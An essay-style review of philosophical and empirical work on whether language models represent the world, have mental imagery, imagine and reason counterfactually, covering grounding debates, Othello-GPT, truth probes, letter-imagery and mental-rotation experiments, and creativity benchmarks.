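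The reply is sound, but the argument is weaker in assuming judges who care only about truth. Real raters choose answers they believe are true. If they share a misconception, a state that tracks their opinion earns more reward than one that tracks the facts. The frog's problem then returns, with "true" and "acceptable to raters" in place of flies and bees. The case for a world-directed function is good where raters look things up or a computer checks the answer, and poor where raters go by impression. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede something similar when they limit the clearest cases to domains where post-training has emphasised accuracy.

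They also argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone is sometimes enough. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a model with limited capacity may predict better by keeping track of the situation than by memorising descriptions of it. They expect this mainly in narrow domains with strict rules, such as board games.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's account depends on a system's history, so two identical networks could differ in whether their states represent anything. Suppose engineers fill a new network with random weights that happen to match exactly those of a fully trained chatbot. The two systems would answer every question identically, but on this account the untrained one's states would represent nothing until it had some training of its own. Philosophers have long argued about a similar case in which lightning strikes a swamp and produces a molecule-for-molecule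 copy of a person. Anyone who thinks the copy would immediately have thoughts about the world should reject this kind of theory for models too. If the theory is right, examining a finished model isn't enough to show that its states represent anything, because we also need to know how it was trained.

### Cameras and robot bodies

On this account, images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They aren't necessary because post-training on text can supply the function that grounding requires.

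CLIP, a 2021 model, learned to match pictures with their captions. Its vectors connect words to images, but because training rewarded it only for finding the right pairs, Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states gained the function of tracking anything beyond those pairs. SayCan, a 2022 robot system, used a language model to break a spoken request into steps that the robot could carry out. Nobody trained the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so its states had the same functions as before, even though its outputs now moved the robot's arm.

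A body does help when training depends on what the body achieves. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models, which learn from images, language, the robot's bodily states and records of its actions. Training preserves some of these models' internal states because those states help the robot bring about a particular result in the world. This is much closer to what Harnad asked for, and no human rater is needed to connect the state to the thing it tracks.

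### Is the grounding borrowed?

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that post-training cannot ground a language model. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the paper came out in 2026.) A frog whose fly detector misfires goes hungry, so the world that the frog's states represent also selects those states. With a language model, raters compare text with their own beliefs, and the model receives only a number that makes similar text more or less likely. Because the raters are in contact with the world and the model only learns to satisfy them, Cojocariu concludes that the model borrows its connection to the world from them.

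Cojocariu adds that the frog's state follows the fly from moment to moment and stops when the fly is taken away. By contrast, fires affected a model's states only through what people once wrote about them. If settlers on Mars brought a model trained on Earth, their own use of "outside" would soon change, because outside would now be a lethal vacuum, but the model would still recommend stepping outside for fresh air. Cojocariu expects it would keep doing so until developers trained it on text written by the settlers.

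This last step underestimates current models, since a settler could mention Mars in the prompt. More importantly, the example doesn't show that the model's states are about nothing. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars, but such a map still represents Earth. Bad advice about Mars suggests that the model's information is out of date, and only something that represents the world can be out of date about it.

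The point about borrowing is harder to answer. A chemistry student who learns from a teacher's marks ends up with beliefs about chemicals rather than about what pleases the teacher, but the student has also handled liquids and burnt fingers. A text-only model has had no such contact with anything. Cojocariu thinks grounding has to begin with lived encounters, like a cat's with a mouse, and that words can only be attached to them afterwards. If grounding means this, text-only models lack it, and Cojocariu accepts that no test conducted in language could reveal the difference. But Coelho Mollo and Millière never claimed that models have experiences, and they say explicitly that a system can have states about the world without understanding anything or being conscious.

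### Othello-GPT and world models

The best evidence that prediction alone can produce representations comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change sides. A player therefore has to know who holds each square to know which moves are legal.

In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board. Nanda and colleagues then found directions in its activations that showed whether each square was empty, held by the player about to move or held by the opponent. When they changed a square in the activations from the opponent's to the player's, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

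This experiment applies the test used for grammatical number to the squares of a board. The probe shows that information about the board is present in the model's internal states, and the flip shows that the model uses it. Training also rewarded the model for predicting the moves in real games, which depend on the board, so there is a good case that the function of these states is to track the board. Othello-GPT therefore seems to have a world model, an internal structure that mirrors the relations among things in some domain and that the system needs in order to succeed.

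The Othello evidence is easy to overinterpret because the full list of moves completely determines the board, so a system that has the list has all the information needed to work out the position. A weather report, by contrast, doesn't determine the weather it describes.

Later research also found that Othello-GPT has no single, consistent procedure for working out the state of the board. It seems to have learned many local rules, some of which conflict, but which together usually give the right answer. Similarly, someone who has memorised hundreds of routes across a city may be able to get almost anywhere without a mental map, but be lost when a road closes. Millière and Buckner conclude that Othello-GPT meets a minimal definition of a world model but not one that requires global coherence. Some researchers also require that a system with a world model play out future moves before choosing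 one, and there is no evidence that Othello-GPT does this. However, it was trained to predict moves rather than to win games, so its training did little to encourage planning.

Transformers can learn a more general procedure, so the patchwork in Othello-GPT isn't an inevitable result of the architecture. In 2025, Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on programs in which variables take their values from other variables, as in a = 3, b = a, c = b. Working out c requires following the chain back to 3. The model relied on shallow shortcuts early in training, but later developed a mechanism that follows the chain step by step, whatever the variables and values are. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model's activations.

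Millière and Buckner consider it more controversial whether models trained on ordinary text have world models of the real world. A 2021 study cited in *The Vector Grounding Problem* found that probes could predict cities' coordinates from several language models' vectors with better than chance accuracy, and did better with larger models. This shows that the models had some geographical information, but not that they used it. Language models also have to keep track of situations described in a passage. Given that Anna lives in Rome and Ben in Oslo, for example, a model has to remember which city goes with which person. In 2023, Feng and Steinhardt found causal evidence that models do this by adding a matching tag, itself a vector, to each person and their attribute. But this mechanism would work just as well if Anna and Ben were fictional.

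### Probes for truth

If a model represents facts about the world, some internal state might distinguish the statements it treats as true from those it treats as false. Several groups have trained probes to find such a state. When Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested these kinds of probes on negations of the statements the probes were trained on, they did worse than chance.

This is more informative than random guessing would have been. Suppose a probe has learned to recognise the sort of simple, affirmative sentence that appears on Wikipedia, rather than truth. It will correctly answer "true" to "Paris is in France". "Paris is not in France" has almost the same words, so the probe may well answer "true" again, which is wrong. A probe that responds to the subject matter and ignores the "not" will be systematically wrong about negations.

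Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a state must meet to count as something like a belief:

- **Accuracy:** it tracks the truth.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic, so that a statement and its negation don't both come out true.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its answers.

They argue that existing probes fail to meet this standard. That doesn't show that models have no such state, since a better probe might find one. The tests are also about two years old now.

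Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic about representation. They reject the argument that models can't represent the world because they learned to predict words, and the argument that memorisation and shortcuts fully explain what models do. Millière and Buckner report that Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models have beliefs, because a model's answers can change with the wording of the question. A model could represent a city's location without having a stable opinion about it.

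### Does statistical sensitivity explain everything?

Miracchi Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, argues that we can explain what language models do without attributing any understanding of meaning to them. Under her Functioning Criterion, a system understands meaning only if the meanings of its internal states, and the relations among those meanings, help to explain how it works and what it does. She doesn't require meaning to directly cause the transitions between states. The states' formal properties can do that, as in any computer, as long as the transitions are consistent with what the states mean.

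Miracchi Titus thinks language models fail this test. The distribution of words in text correlates strongly with their meanings, so a system that tracks only that distribution will produce text that looks meaningful. She calls this explanation the Statistical Hypothesis and prefers it because developers optimise these models to predict text from such statistics. She thinks the extra training ChatGPT received doesn't change this.

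Learning from statistics doesn't rule out representing the world, because sensitivity to statistics may be how a model tracks the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this point about other research that explains models' behaviour by their training objective. Similarly, a frog's fly detector responds to small, dark, moving shapes, but this doesn't show that it fails to represent flies. We need a case in which an explanation based on statistics alone and one that includes representation of the world predict different results. Miracchi Titus agrees that studies of what causes a model's behaviour are a promising way to find one, but she judged that one such study of BERT did not yet provide strong evidence of sensitivity to meaning.

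Erasing grammatical number doesn't help decide whether a model represents the world, since a model could use a noun's number without grasping what the noun means. Othello-GPT is a harder case for the Statistical Hypothesis. When researchers flip a square in the model's internal board, the list of moves it has received stays the same, so statistics about which moves tend to follow that list give no reason for its predictions to change. The altered board does give a reason, and the predictions change to match it. One can still describe the result without mentioning Othello, as a change in some numbers that causes a change in others, but that description doesn't tell us which predictions to expect.

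For models trained on ordinary text, the evidence is less decisive. Murphy and Brostow used a similar intervention to make a model identify an elephant in a photo of a dog. But they chose the direction they added because it makes the word "elephant" more likely, so the Statistical Hypothesis can explain why the model produced that word. A better test would check whether the change also affects related answers, such as whether the animal has a trunk or is too heavy to lift.

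## Mental imagery in systems that work with text

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shen-yi Liao and Tamar Gendler define imagining, roughly, as representing something without aiming at how things actually are. For example, it is a mistake to believe that Paris is in Spain, but you can imagine it there without making a mistake, because you aren't trying to get the city's location right.

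People can imagine things with or without mental pictures. Picturing an elephant in your kitchen takes mental imagery, which is perception-like representation without a present stimulus. You can also suppose that the elephant has a legal right to be there, and it's hard to say what a picture would add. Peter Langland-Hassan, in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, calls these imagistic and attitudinal imagining. Another philosopher, Amy Kind, has argued that imagination requires imagery, so on her view mere supposing doesn't count.

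Language models do something like supposing whenever they continue a story or work through a hypothetical case. It is less clear whether a system that works with text can have mental imagery. Having mental imagery might mean succeeding at tasks for which people use imagery, having some internal states that are like images, or experiencing something like seeing. Evidence that a system does one of these is often weak evidence that it does the others.

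### Pictures or descriptions

Psychologists have argued since the early 1970s about what mental images are. Stephen Kosslyn held that they are pictorial, with parts arranged much like those of the object. Zenon Pylyshyn held that they are propositional, meaning they are descriptions in some inner code, such as "the handle is to the left of the cup". Both sides accept that imagining a cup can feel like looking at one, but they disagree about the format in which the mind stores and uses the information.

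The best-known evidence that mental images are like pictures comes from mental rotation. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people two drawings of block figures and asked whether they were the same figure from different angles. The time people took to answer rose linearly with the angle between the drawings, as if they were turning an image at a steady speed. Pylyshyn responded to results of this kind by arguing that people know real objects take longer to turn further, and may reproduce this timing when asked to imagine turning them. Brain scans have since shown similar activity when people see things and when they imagine them, and *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) reports that the pictorial view now dominates psychology.

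People with aphantasia, who make up between 1% and 4% of the population, say they have no mental images at all, yet they do almost as well as everyone else on imagery tasks. This is a problem for the view that such tasks require pictures in the mind's eye. In one study of mental rotation, people with aphantasia were slower but more accurate. Many say they use verbal strategies, as we would expect if Pylyshyn's account is right.

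A pictorialist can reply that people with aphantasia have images without being conscious of them. Another possibility is that imagery is two abilities, one for how things look and one for where they are, and that aphantasia mainly affects the first. When researchers asked them to draw scenes from memory, people with aphantasia had trouble with the objects but not the layout.

People's reports can't settle this, because we are poor judges of how our minds work and because everyone who has mental images also has language. McCarty and Morales therefore turned to language models, which they believe have language but no picture-like representations.

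### The D and the J

In 1989, Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah introduced a task in which people imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left and attach a capital J to the middle of its bottom edge. The result looks like an umbrella. Finke wrote a year later that such tasks were "virtually impossible" without imagery.

McCarty and Morales used 12 items from the original study and wrote 48 new ones so that the models could not have seen them in training. In one new item, you put two lowercase o's side by side, push them together, set a third on top and add a v underneath. Good answers include balloons, a bouquet and ice cream. The models received the instructions as text. A hundred people each heard recordings of 15 items and were not allowed to draw.

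Because many items have several reasonable answers, 376 other people rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer fitted a drawing of the intended figure. McCarty and Morales also rated every answer, partly because the other raters kept giving high marks to literal answers such as "bd". The final score averages the two sets of ratings. The percentages below are average ratings divided by 5, not shares of correct answers, so an answer that doesn't fit at all still scores 20%. The human score of 54.7% corresponds to an average rating of 2.7.

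| | Share of the maximum score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.0% |
| o3-Pro | 66.6% |
| o3 | 64.1% |
| o3, generating images | 55.3% |
| People | 54.7% |
| o4-mini | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.5% |
| GPT-4.1, generating images | 38.3% |

The top three models did significantly better than people, while o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.1 did about as well as people. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have since overtaken them. People answered "I don't know" or something similar 54 times and the models never did, which may have helped the models a little. But those responses made up under 4% of people's answers, too few to explain much of the gap.

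The models did better when they reasoned for longer. GPT-5 scored 16.4 percentage points lower on its low reasoning setting than on high, and 26.2 points lower on minimal, well below the human average. McCarty and Morales also had some models generate a picture at each step and take it into account. This should have helped if the task depends on pictures, but o3 scored 8.8 points lower, and two other models did slightly worse or no better. This is weak evidence against the pictorial view, because image generators in 2025 were bad at combining parts correctly, and incorrect pictures can lower performance.

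### How to find the umbrella without a picture

It is fairly easy to see how a description could be enough for the umbrella. Put the straight stroke of the D between the points (0, −1) and (0, 1), with the curve reaching out to (1, 0). A quarter turn to the left sends every point (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*, *x*):

| Part of the D | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the stroke | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |
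| Upper end of the stroke | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Furthest point of the curve | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The stroke now lies flat, with the curve above it. Hanging a J from the middle of the stroke gives a dome on a stick with a hooked end, which anyone who has read enough about umbrellas can identify as an umbrella. No step requires looking at anything. A picture would make some of this easier, since you could see that the stick is under the middle of the dome instead of working it out, but the numbers contain the same information.

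The leading models are closed, so nobody outside the companies can check whether they do anything like this. Longer reasoning improves their results, which fits the idea that they work out the answer in words, but it also improves results on many other tasks.

McCarty and Morales conclude that propositional reasoning may be enough for a task that psychologists had long thought required mental images. Their human results are consistent with this, since scores on a standard questionnaire about the vividness of imagery did not predict success. The one participant with the lowest possible vividness score, indicating aphantasia, ranked fifth out of 100, while four of the seven people with extremely vivid imagery ranked 77th or lower. One person with aphantasia proves very little, but if the task tested imagery, vivid imagery would probably have helped.

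GPT-5 and o3 received only text in the main experiment, but their developers had also trained them on images. The experiment therefore shows that a system can do the task without being given an image, but not that it could do so after learning from text alone. McCarty and Morales acknowledge the training on images and answer that such models turn images into vectors that are "not visual in nature". This doesn't settle the question, because the brain also turns light into something that isn't a picture in any obvious sense, and the dispute is about whether the result can work like a picture.

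McCarty and Morales (2026), in *Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large Language Models*, found that people and models made radically different patterns of mistakes on a large proportion of the items. Models' answers were more alike than people's, although individual people's answers often received higher ratings. Both people and models sometimes got an intermediate step wrong. For example, a balloon with a string and a bow can turn into a stick figure if the proportions are off. Different mistakes suggest different methods, so the models' high scores are poor evidence that they do what people do. But people with and without aphantasia may also use different methods, and nobody concludes from this that one group can't do the task.

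### How vivid is the bonfire?

Psychologists usually measure imagery by asking people to rate it. One questionnaire asks how vividly you can picture a rising sun or a friend's face, and another covers seven kinds of imagery, such as the smell of fresh paint and the feel of fur. A language model can produce plausible ratings because people have written a lot about things like sunrises. Ranjan and Odegaard (2025), in *Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans*, instead studied how the ratings relate to one another.

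The researchers collected 2,743 sets of human answers from Florida, Poland and London, with some people in Florida answering both questionnaires. For each questionnaire they drew a network in which every imagined scene is a point. Two points are linked if people who imagine one scene vividly also tend to imagine the other vividly, after accounting for their ratings of all the other scenes. They then used a program to find clusters of closely linked points. On the questionnaire about seven kinds of imagery, the clusters closely matched those kinds, scoring between 0.87 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. For example, people who vividly imagine the smell of burning wood tend to imagine other smells vividly too. On the visual questionnaire, the clusters matched the types of scene more loosely, with scores from 0.27 to 0.40. The same scenes also tended to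 be central to the network in each country.

The six language models mostly produced a single cluster containing everything, with a median score of 0. Letting a model see its earlier ratings made little difference. Ranjan and Odegaard suggest that the human networks reflect how experience organises memory, and that training on language doesn't reproduce this at any scale.

The experiment can't support a conclusion that broad. A network of this kind needs a population whose members differ, and here the population consisted of prompts. Each simulated person was the same model given a few persona statements and, in four of the five conditions, a definition of some level of imagery, from aphantasia to images almost as lifelike as sight. A persona that mentions a job and a pet doesn't indicate whether the person imagines smells better than sounds. But a statement that someone has extremely vivid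 images should raise every rating at once, and ratings that rise and fall together would form one cluster. The prompts may therefore explain the result just as well as the models do.

The models were also small. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, two were Meta's Llama models, and all ran on one graphics processor. When McCarty and Morales tried five small open models on the 12 original letter puzzles, the models succeeded only once in total. We can learn little from either result about the best models of the time, let alone current ones.

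The models gave their ratings in character, so each rating was a guess about what such a person would say. Human ratings are supposed to report the person's own imagery. The experiment did not test whether a model's ratings were true of the model, and even a perfect match between the networks would have shown that the model can predict how people's imagery varies, not that it has imagery itself.

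### Turning blocks and drawing diagrams

Solid objects are harder to describe than letters in a plane. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (Hayashi and Hirata, 2026) tested models on solid objects with a version of Shepard and Metzler's task. The model sees a picture of a small stack of cubes and three other stacks, and has to pick the one that can't be the first stack rotated. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and people are right about 79% of the time. GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, was right 50% of the time.

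Hayashi and Hirata then gave the model a program to rotate the stack. The model could send a command such as "left:30" and get back a picture from the new angle. If its only trouble had been holding a turning object in mind, this should have solved the problem. Over ten runs its accuracy was between 50% and 62.5%.

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer directly, without the program | 50% |
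| Turn the stacks step by step | 50–62.5% |
| Look through a full circle of views | 52.5% |
| Reset every stack to the same standard view | 85–97.5% |

Resetting made the task easy because matching stacks then looked identical and could be compared as flat pictures. Without resetting, the model used the program mainly to inspect the stacks. It described them in words, such as a plate of four cubes with one attached below, and tried to reason from the descriptions. Hayashi and Hirata never saw it rotate a stack until two views matched and use that match as the answer.

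They call this "functional aphantasia" and say they mean it only as a metaphor. The metaphor is misleading, because people with aphantasia are good at mental rotation. The model lacked the more basic ability to get reliable information about depth and movement from pictures. We can infer little from that failure about whether the model could imagine a rotation from a description.

The human baseline also depends heavily on the task. In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), people got only 46.4% of the 90-degree mental rotation questions right. Models scored between 3.5% and 40.1%, with Claude the highest.

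Some newer models can produce pictures while they reason, as a person might sketch a problem on paper. *MentisOculi* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on puzzles for which sketches ought to be useful. The models often drew the wrong thing, and they often failed to use correct pictures when the researchers supplied them, so better drawing alone would not have fixed the problem.

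A picture can also affect a model's answer while doing little to improve it. *See2Think* (2026) found that intermediate pictures sometimes gave four models little direct benefit, yet corrupting the pictures strongly affected their decisions. In these cases the models depended on their pictures but could have done about as well without them, which complicates the use of interventions to test whether a system uses a state.

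Other researchers have trained models to reason with image-like vectors instead of drawings. In *Machine Mental Imagery*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Mirage to insert blocks of vectors into its written reasoning. Early in training these vectors had to match the vectors of real images, and later they only had to help with the task. They report that this improved the model's reasoning. *Mental Imagery That Matters* (2026) disturbed either the blocks or the surrounding text and measured how much less probable the model's answer became. In Mirage and similar systems, disturbing the text lowered the probability much more, so the answers depended mainly on the words, even though the blocks seemed like good candidates for mental images.

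### Looking for images in the activations

A model might also have image-like states that nobody trained it to produce. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) describes a way to look for them in models that can both write text and generate pictures. While the model processes a question, the researchers take its internal state at some word, rescale it and pass it to the model's image generator. The resulting picture can show things not named in the question, so a question about an animal with a trunk might produce a picture of an elephant. In most of the models, such objects appeared at the middle layers and faded towards the final ones.

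This is good evidence that the state carries information about elephants, but it doesn't show that the state is an image. An illustrator can draw an elephant from the word "elephant", and the drawing will have a colour and a posture that the word didn't specify. The details of the model's picture may likewise come from the part of the model that draws. The state would be pictorial if its parts stood for parts of the elephant and preserved their arrangement, and we can't tell whether they do by drawing the state.

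Rotation gives a better test, because a system that rotates an image should end up in much the same state as one that sees the rotated object. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026), researchers showed a model a string of characters and asked how it would read after a rotation. For example, "MOM" upside down looks like "WOW". The model's internal state moved part of the way towards the state it had when reading the rotated string, but the model still tended to answer with the original string. It may therefore form some trace of the rotated view but fail to use it.

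Results from text-only problems suggest that training on images can matter even when a model is given no image. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) identified a direction in the activations of models that had learned from images, and intervened on it while the models solved problems stated in words. With this intervention, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 78% to 23% on easy mental rotation problems and from 61% to 15% on hard ones.

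These are large drops, but the researchers warn that the intervention may also have interfered with completing the answers. Their main evidence comes from perspective-taking tasks, which involve working out how a scene looks from somewhere else, and they treat the rotation results as additional support. If they are right, a model that has learned from images may draw on visual information when it solves the umbrella puzzle. That would weaken the claim that language alone is enough, though it wouldn't show that the visual information is in the form of a picture.

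Models can also change what they represent when instructed to. In one experiment in *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a model was given a photo and produced the fixed sentence "This is a photo of a…", ending with the correct word. The prompt first told it either to imagine an unrelated object or not to think about that object. The object's representation was more active after "imagine" than after "do not think about". Since the model produced the same sentence each time, its output can't explain the difference.

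This is close to asking a person to picture something, and none of the other experiments comes closer to imagining on request. But an active representation of an elephant might be a concept rather than an image. Previous work had found the same effect in text models.

### Could a model tell us?

We can ask people whether they see a mental image, but the same paper gives a reason not to trust a model's answer. The researchers inserted a word as the model's answer to "What is the main object?" and then asked whether it had intended that answer. The model accepted the right word in 97% of trials and rejected an unrelated word in 99%. This could reflect self-knowledge, but the model seems to have checked the word against the photo rather than against its own earlier state. When the researchers added the unrelated concept to the model's activations beforehand, so that it had in a sense been thinking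 of that object, it still accepted the word in at most 1.3% of trials. Text models had behaved differently in a similar test, so the result may not hold for every system.

A model that reports a vivid mental image of an umbrella could be repeating how people describe such images. A denial proves no more, since developers can train a model to say it has no mental images.

None of the tasks can detect experience either, since people with aphantasia can succeed at them without experiencing images. If they do so by using unconscious images, then imagery doesn't require experience, and a model could in principle have images without experiencing anything. If they use descriptions instead, then the tasks don't require imagery, and a model's success is no evidence that it has images. Pictorialists who explain aphantasia by unconscious images therefore can't also say that models lack imagery simply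 because they aren't conscious. They need to show that the models' states have the wrong format.

### Does imagination need images or consciousness?

In late 2023, Langland-Hassan examined an argument that most AI systems don't imagine, because imagination requires mental imagery, mental imagery is pictorial, and these systems have no pictorial states. He thinks each step is open to doubt.

If Pylyshyn is right that human imagery isn't pictorial, a machine wouldn't need pictures to have imagery. The philosopher Bence Nanay's definition of mental imagery doesn't mention pictures either. He defines it as perceptual processing not triggered by corresponding sensory stimulation. Langland-Hassan suggests that generative AI might satisfy this definition, because it makes new images by reusing what it learned while telling images apart. This is plausible for some systems that have learned from pictures.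 A model that has only processed text has no perceptual processing to reuse, unless reading tokens counts as perception, in which case almost any computation on stored data would be imagery.

He also denies that all imagining involves imagery, since many philosophers accept attitudinal imagining, which doesn't require it. This seems to be his best reply. Someone who supposes that interest rates will double and works out what would follow has represented a situation without taking it to be real, whether or not they picture anything. Kind can refuse to call this imagination, but then her conclusion that systems without imagery don't imagine doesn't settle whether they can do everything people can do by supposing.

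Langland-Hassan's positive argument is based on creativity. He takes "imagination" to be partly a name for whatever produces creative work, so he thinks that if a system's work really is creative, we should presume that the system imagines unless there is strong reason not to. Kind disagrees, and describes a mathematician, Marisol, who finds a creative solution by steps that come to her automatically and without images. Kind sees no reason to say that Marisol imagined anything. Langland-Hassan answers that artists often describe their best ideas as arriving in this way, and that it would be odd to say they hadn't used their imagination.

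Some people grant that a system's work looks creative but still deny that the system imagines. He suspects that their real worry is about consciousness, which he says creative work doesn't generally require. Paul Simon, for example, has said that he consciously tries not to think about what a song should say, because what he makes up deliberately is predictable.

Simon's remark shows that a person needn't be conscious of how an idea arises. But Simon was awake, had lived through the things he wrote about, and could hear whether a line was good. His unconscious might depend on all of this. We therefore can't tell from his example whether a system that has never been conscious could imagine, just as we couldn't tell from our unconscious grasp of what "it" refers to in a sentence whether such a system could understand.

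Anyone who claims that imagining requires consciousness needs a reason beyond the fact that picturing something usually feels like something. For imagery, the reason might be that an image nobody experiences is only stored information, though anyone who accepts unconscious imagery in aphantasia has already rejected that. It is harder to find a reason why supposing would require consciousness, since supposing that interest rates will double doesn't seem to feel like anything in particular.

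## Counterfactual thinking and new ideas

Supposing that interest rates will double is useful only if you can work out the consequences, which may never have been written down. Many critics doubt that language models can work out such consequences, because they think a system fitted to past text can only recombine that text.

In one sense, language models only recombine existing material, but so does every English novel, since it recombines 26 letters. The philosopher Margaret Boden defined creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable, and she counted unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas as one kind of it. So critics who object that models only recombine must mean that models can't find combinations that are both new and valuable.

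### New to whom?

Boden distinguished two kinds of novelty. An idea is personally new if the person has never had it before, and historically new if nobody has. If a child notices that two odd numbers always add up to an even one, the idea is personally new but not historically new, because people have known it for more than two thousand years.

With people, it is easier to establish that an idea is new to the person than that it is new in history, because we know roughly what a child's teachers have covered. With language models, historical novelty is often easier to establish. Almost any familiar idea may appear somewhere in a model's training text, and this is hard to check, but an idea that is new in history can't have been in that text.

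Langland-Hassan thinks personal novelty is enough for creativity, because that is what we mean when we call an ordinary adult creative. He cites a 2023 experiment in which Erik Guzik and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 24 undergraduates on the verbal part of the Torrance tests, which ask people to list alternative uses for an object or guess the consequences of an event. In the best of its eight sessions, GPT-4 matched or beat the top student on fluency, flexibility and originality. The test is copyrighted and its questions were probably not online, but the web is full of similar exercises with answers, so we can't tell how many of GPT-4's ideas were new to it.

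Langland-Hassan's example of historical novelty is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves that surprised experts. Human players' moves later became better and more varied. He quotes the music producer Rick Rubin, who thinks AlphaGo could surprise experts because it learned the game without human examples. But the version that beat Lee started from records of human games, and only a later version, AlphaGo Zero, did without them. Both improved by playing against themselves, and every game ended in a clear win or loss, a signal that next-token prediction doesn't provide.

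### A blurry JPEG of the web

In a 2023 essay in *The New Yorker*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. JPEG compression shrinks a picture by discarding detail, and software fills the gaps with plausible estimates when someone opens the file. Chiang thought a language model does much the same with text. He thought it looks intelligent because it paraphrases, and that we would call it rote memory if the model quoted its sources exactly. He also thought a blurry copy of unoriginal work is a bad starting point for original work.

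Langland-Hassan replies that models can answer questions whose answers were not in their training text. GPT-4 could explain why an employee in a made-up story avoided a task and later bragged about it, and it scored at the 93rd percentile on the verbal part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. He is right that a summary of old text wouldn't contain the explanation of a new story. The exam is weaker evidence, since SAT questions resemble one another and practice questions are widely available.

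Compression can also involve learning general rules. The shortest way to store a million sums is to store the rule for addition, and anyone who has the rule can do other sums too. Chiang made this point himself, and observed that the models of the time got long sums wrong. His case therefore rested partly on evidence about those models that is now out of date.

### Changing one rule

Researchers can test whether a model has learned a rule or only memorised its results by giving it a counterfactual task, which is a familiar problem with one rule changed. For example, 27 + 36 is 63 in ordinary arithmetic but 64 in base 9, where the second column from the right counts nines instead of tens. Seven plus six is thirteen, which is one nine with four left over, so you write 4 and carry 1. A system that only remembers common sums would answer 63.

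In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 did far worse at arithmetic in base 9 than in base 10. They saw similar drops on other altered tasks, such as reading Python programs in which lists start at position one instead of zero. GPT-4 still did better than chance on these, so it had learned some of the rules. Current models no longer fail at these tasks, or at the shuffled-alphabet problems from the same year.

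Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Better Think Thrice* that models still do poorly on such questions. Their example is "Suppose 6 is a prime number. Then is 6 divisible by 2?" A model has to apply the supposition and work out its consequences, and they think training doesn't prepare it for this because the training data contain only facts. This can't be right as stated, since the data include novels, legal arguments and proofs by contradiction, which are full of false suppositions. The example is also strange. If 6 were prime, 2 wouldn't divide it, but if 6 is still 2 × 3, then 2 does. A model that answers "yes" may have ignored the supposition, or it may have kept 6 = 2 × 3 fixed.

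Their test does not need an agreed answer. Suppose a baker sells 12 loaves at £2 each and the model gives her takings as £24. The prompt then raises the price to £3 and afterwards returns it to £2. If the model followed both changes, its last answer should match its first. But a model that ignored both changes would also pass, as would one that copied its first answer, which is still in its context. On school mathematics, most of the models were right more often than they were consistent, while on short computer programs the reverse was true. Lin and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised much of the mathematics. All six were small open models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest reasoning models.

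The best evidence that the best models can reason counterfactually is indirect and comes from mathematics. Proofs often make temporary assumptions and draw conclusions that hold only under them. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes how an internal Claude model proved Valiant's conjecture in November 2026. The conjecture concerns two sums over a table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 table, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. There are fast ways to calculate determinants of large tables, and the conjecture is that no comparably fast way exists for permanents, at least using addition and multiplication. The 70-page proof has passed Lean, a program that checks every logical step and would have rejected any step where the model lost track of its assumptions. This suggests that the best models can reason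 reliably from a supposition in mathematics, where it is unusually clear which facts stay fixed.

### Making things up within the rules

Everyday suppositions leave more open. For example, a good account of what would happen if every cup remembered the last drink poured into it has to invent details, but they can't be arbitrary. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, built a benchmark called Whiteboard to distinguish this kind of invention from the arbitrary kind. They wanted to test whether imagination and hallucination (asserting things without support) come from the same tendency. If they do, more imaginative models may be less trustworthy.

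They gave 79 models the same 80 tasks. Some asked for a story that fits a sheet of facts, some for a repair using only the listed tools, and some for the consequences of one impossible premise. Each prompt said what the model was allowed to invent. A program then scored each response for both imagination and hallucination. One version of the imagination score includes a support check, *g*, between 0 and 1:

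$$I_{\text{gated}} = g \times I_{\text{raw}}$$

A response with a raw score of 0.8 keeps that score if it stays within the rules (*g* = 1), but its score drops to 0.2 if *g* is 0.25.

In one response about the cups, people stopped sharing them and baristas checked a cup's memory before refilling it. The response got top marks for imagination, and the program found nothing impossible in it. In another task, the premise was that footsteps glow for a minute, with no further magic allowed. One response described floors that make the glow easier to see and security systems that detect it. It also got top marks for imagination, but it got the maximum score for violating logic. That seems harsh, since an ordinary camera can detect a glow. Whether an invention counts as allowed depends on the scoring rules as well as on the response.

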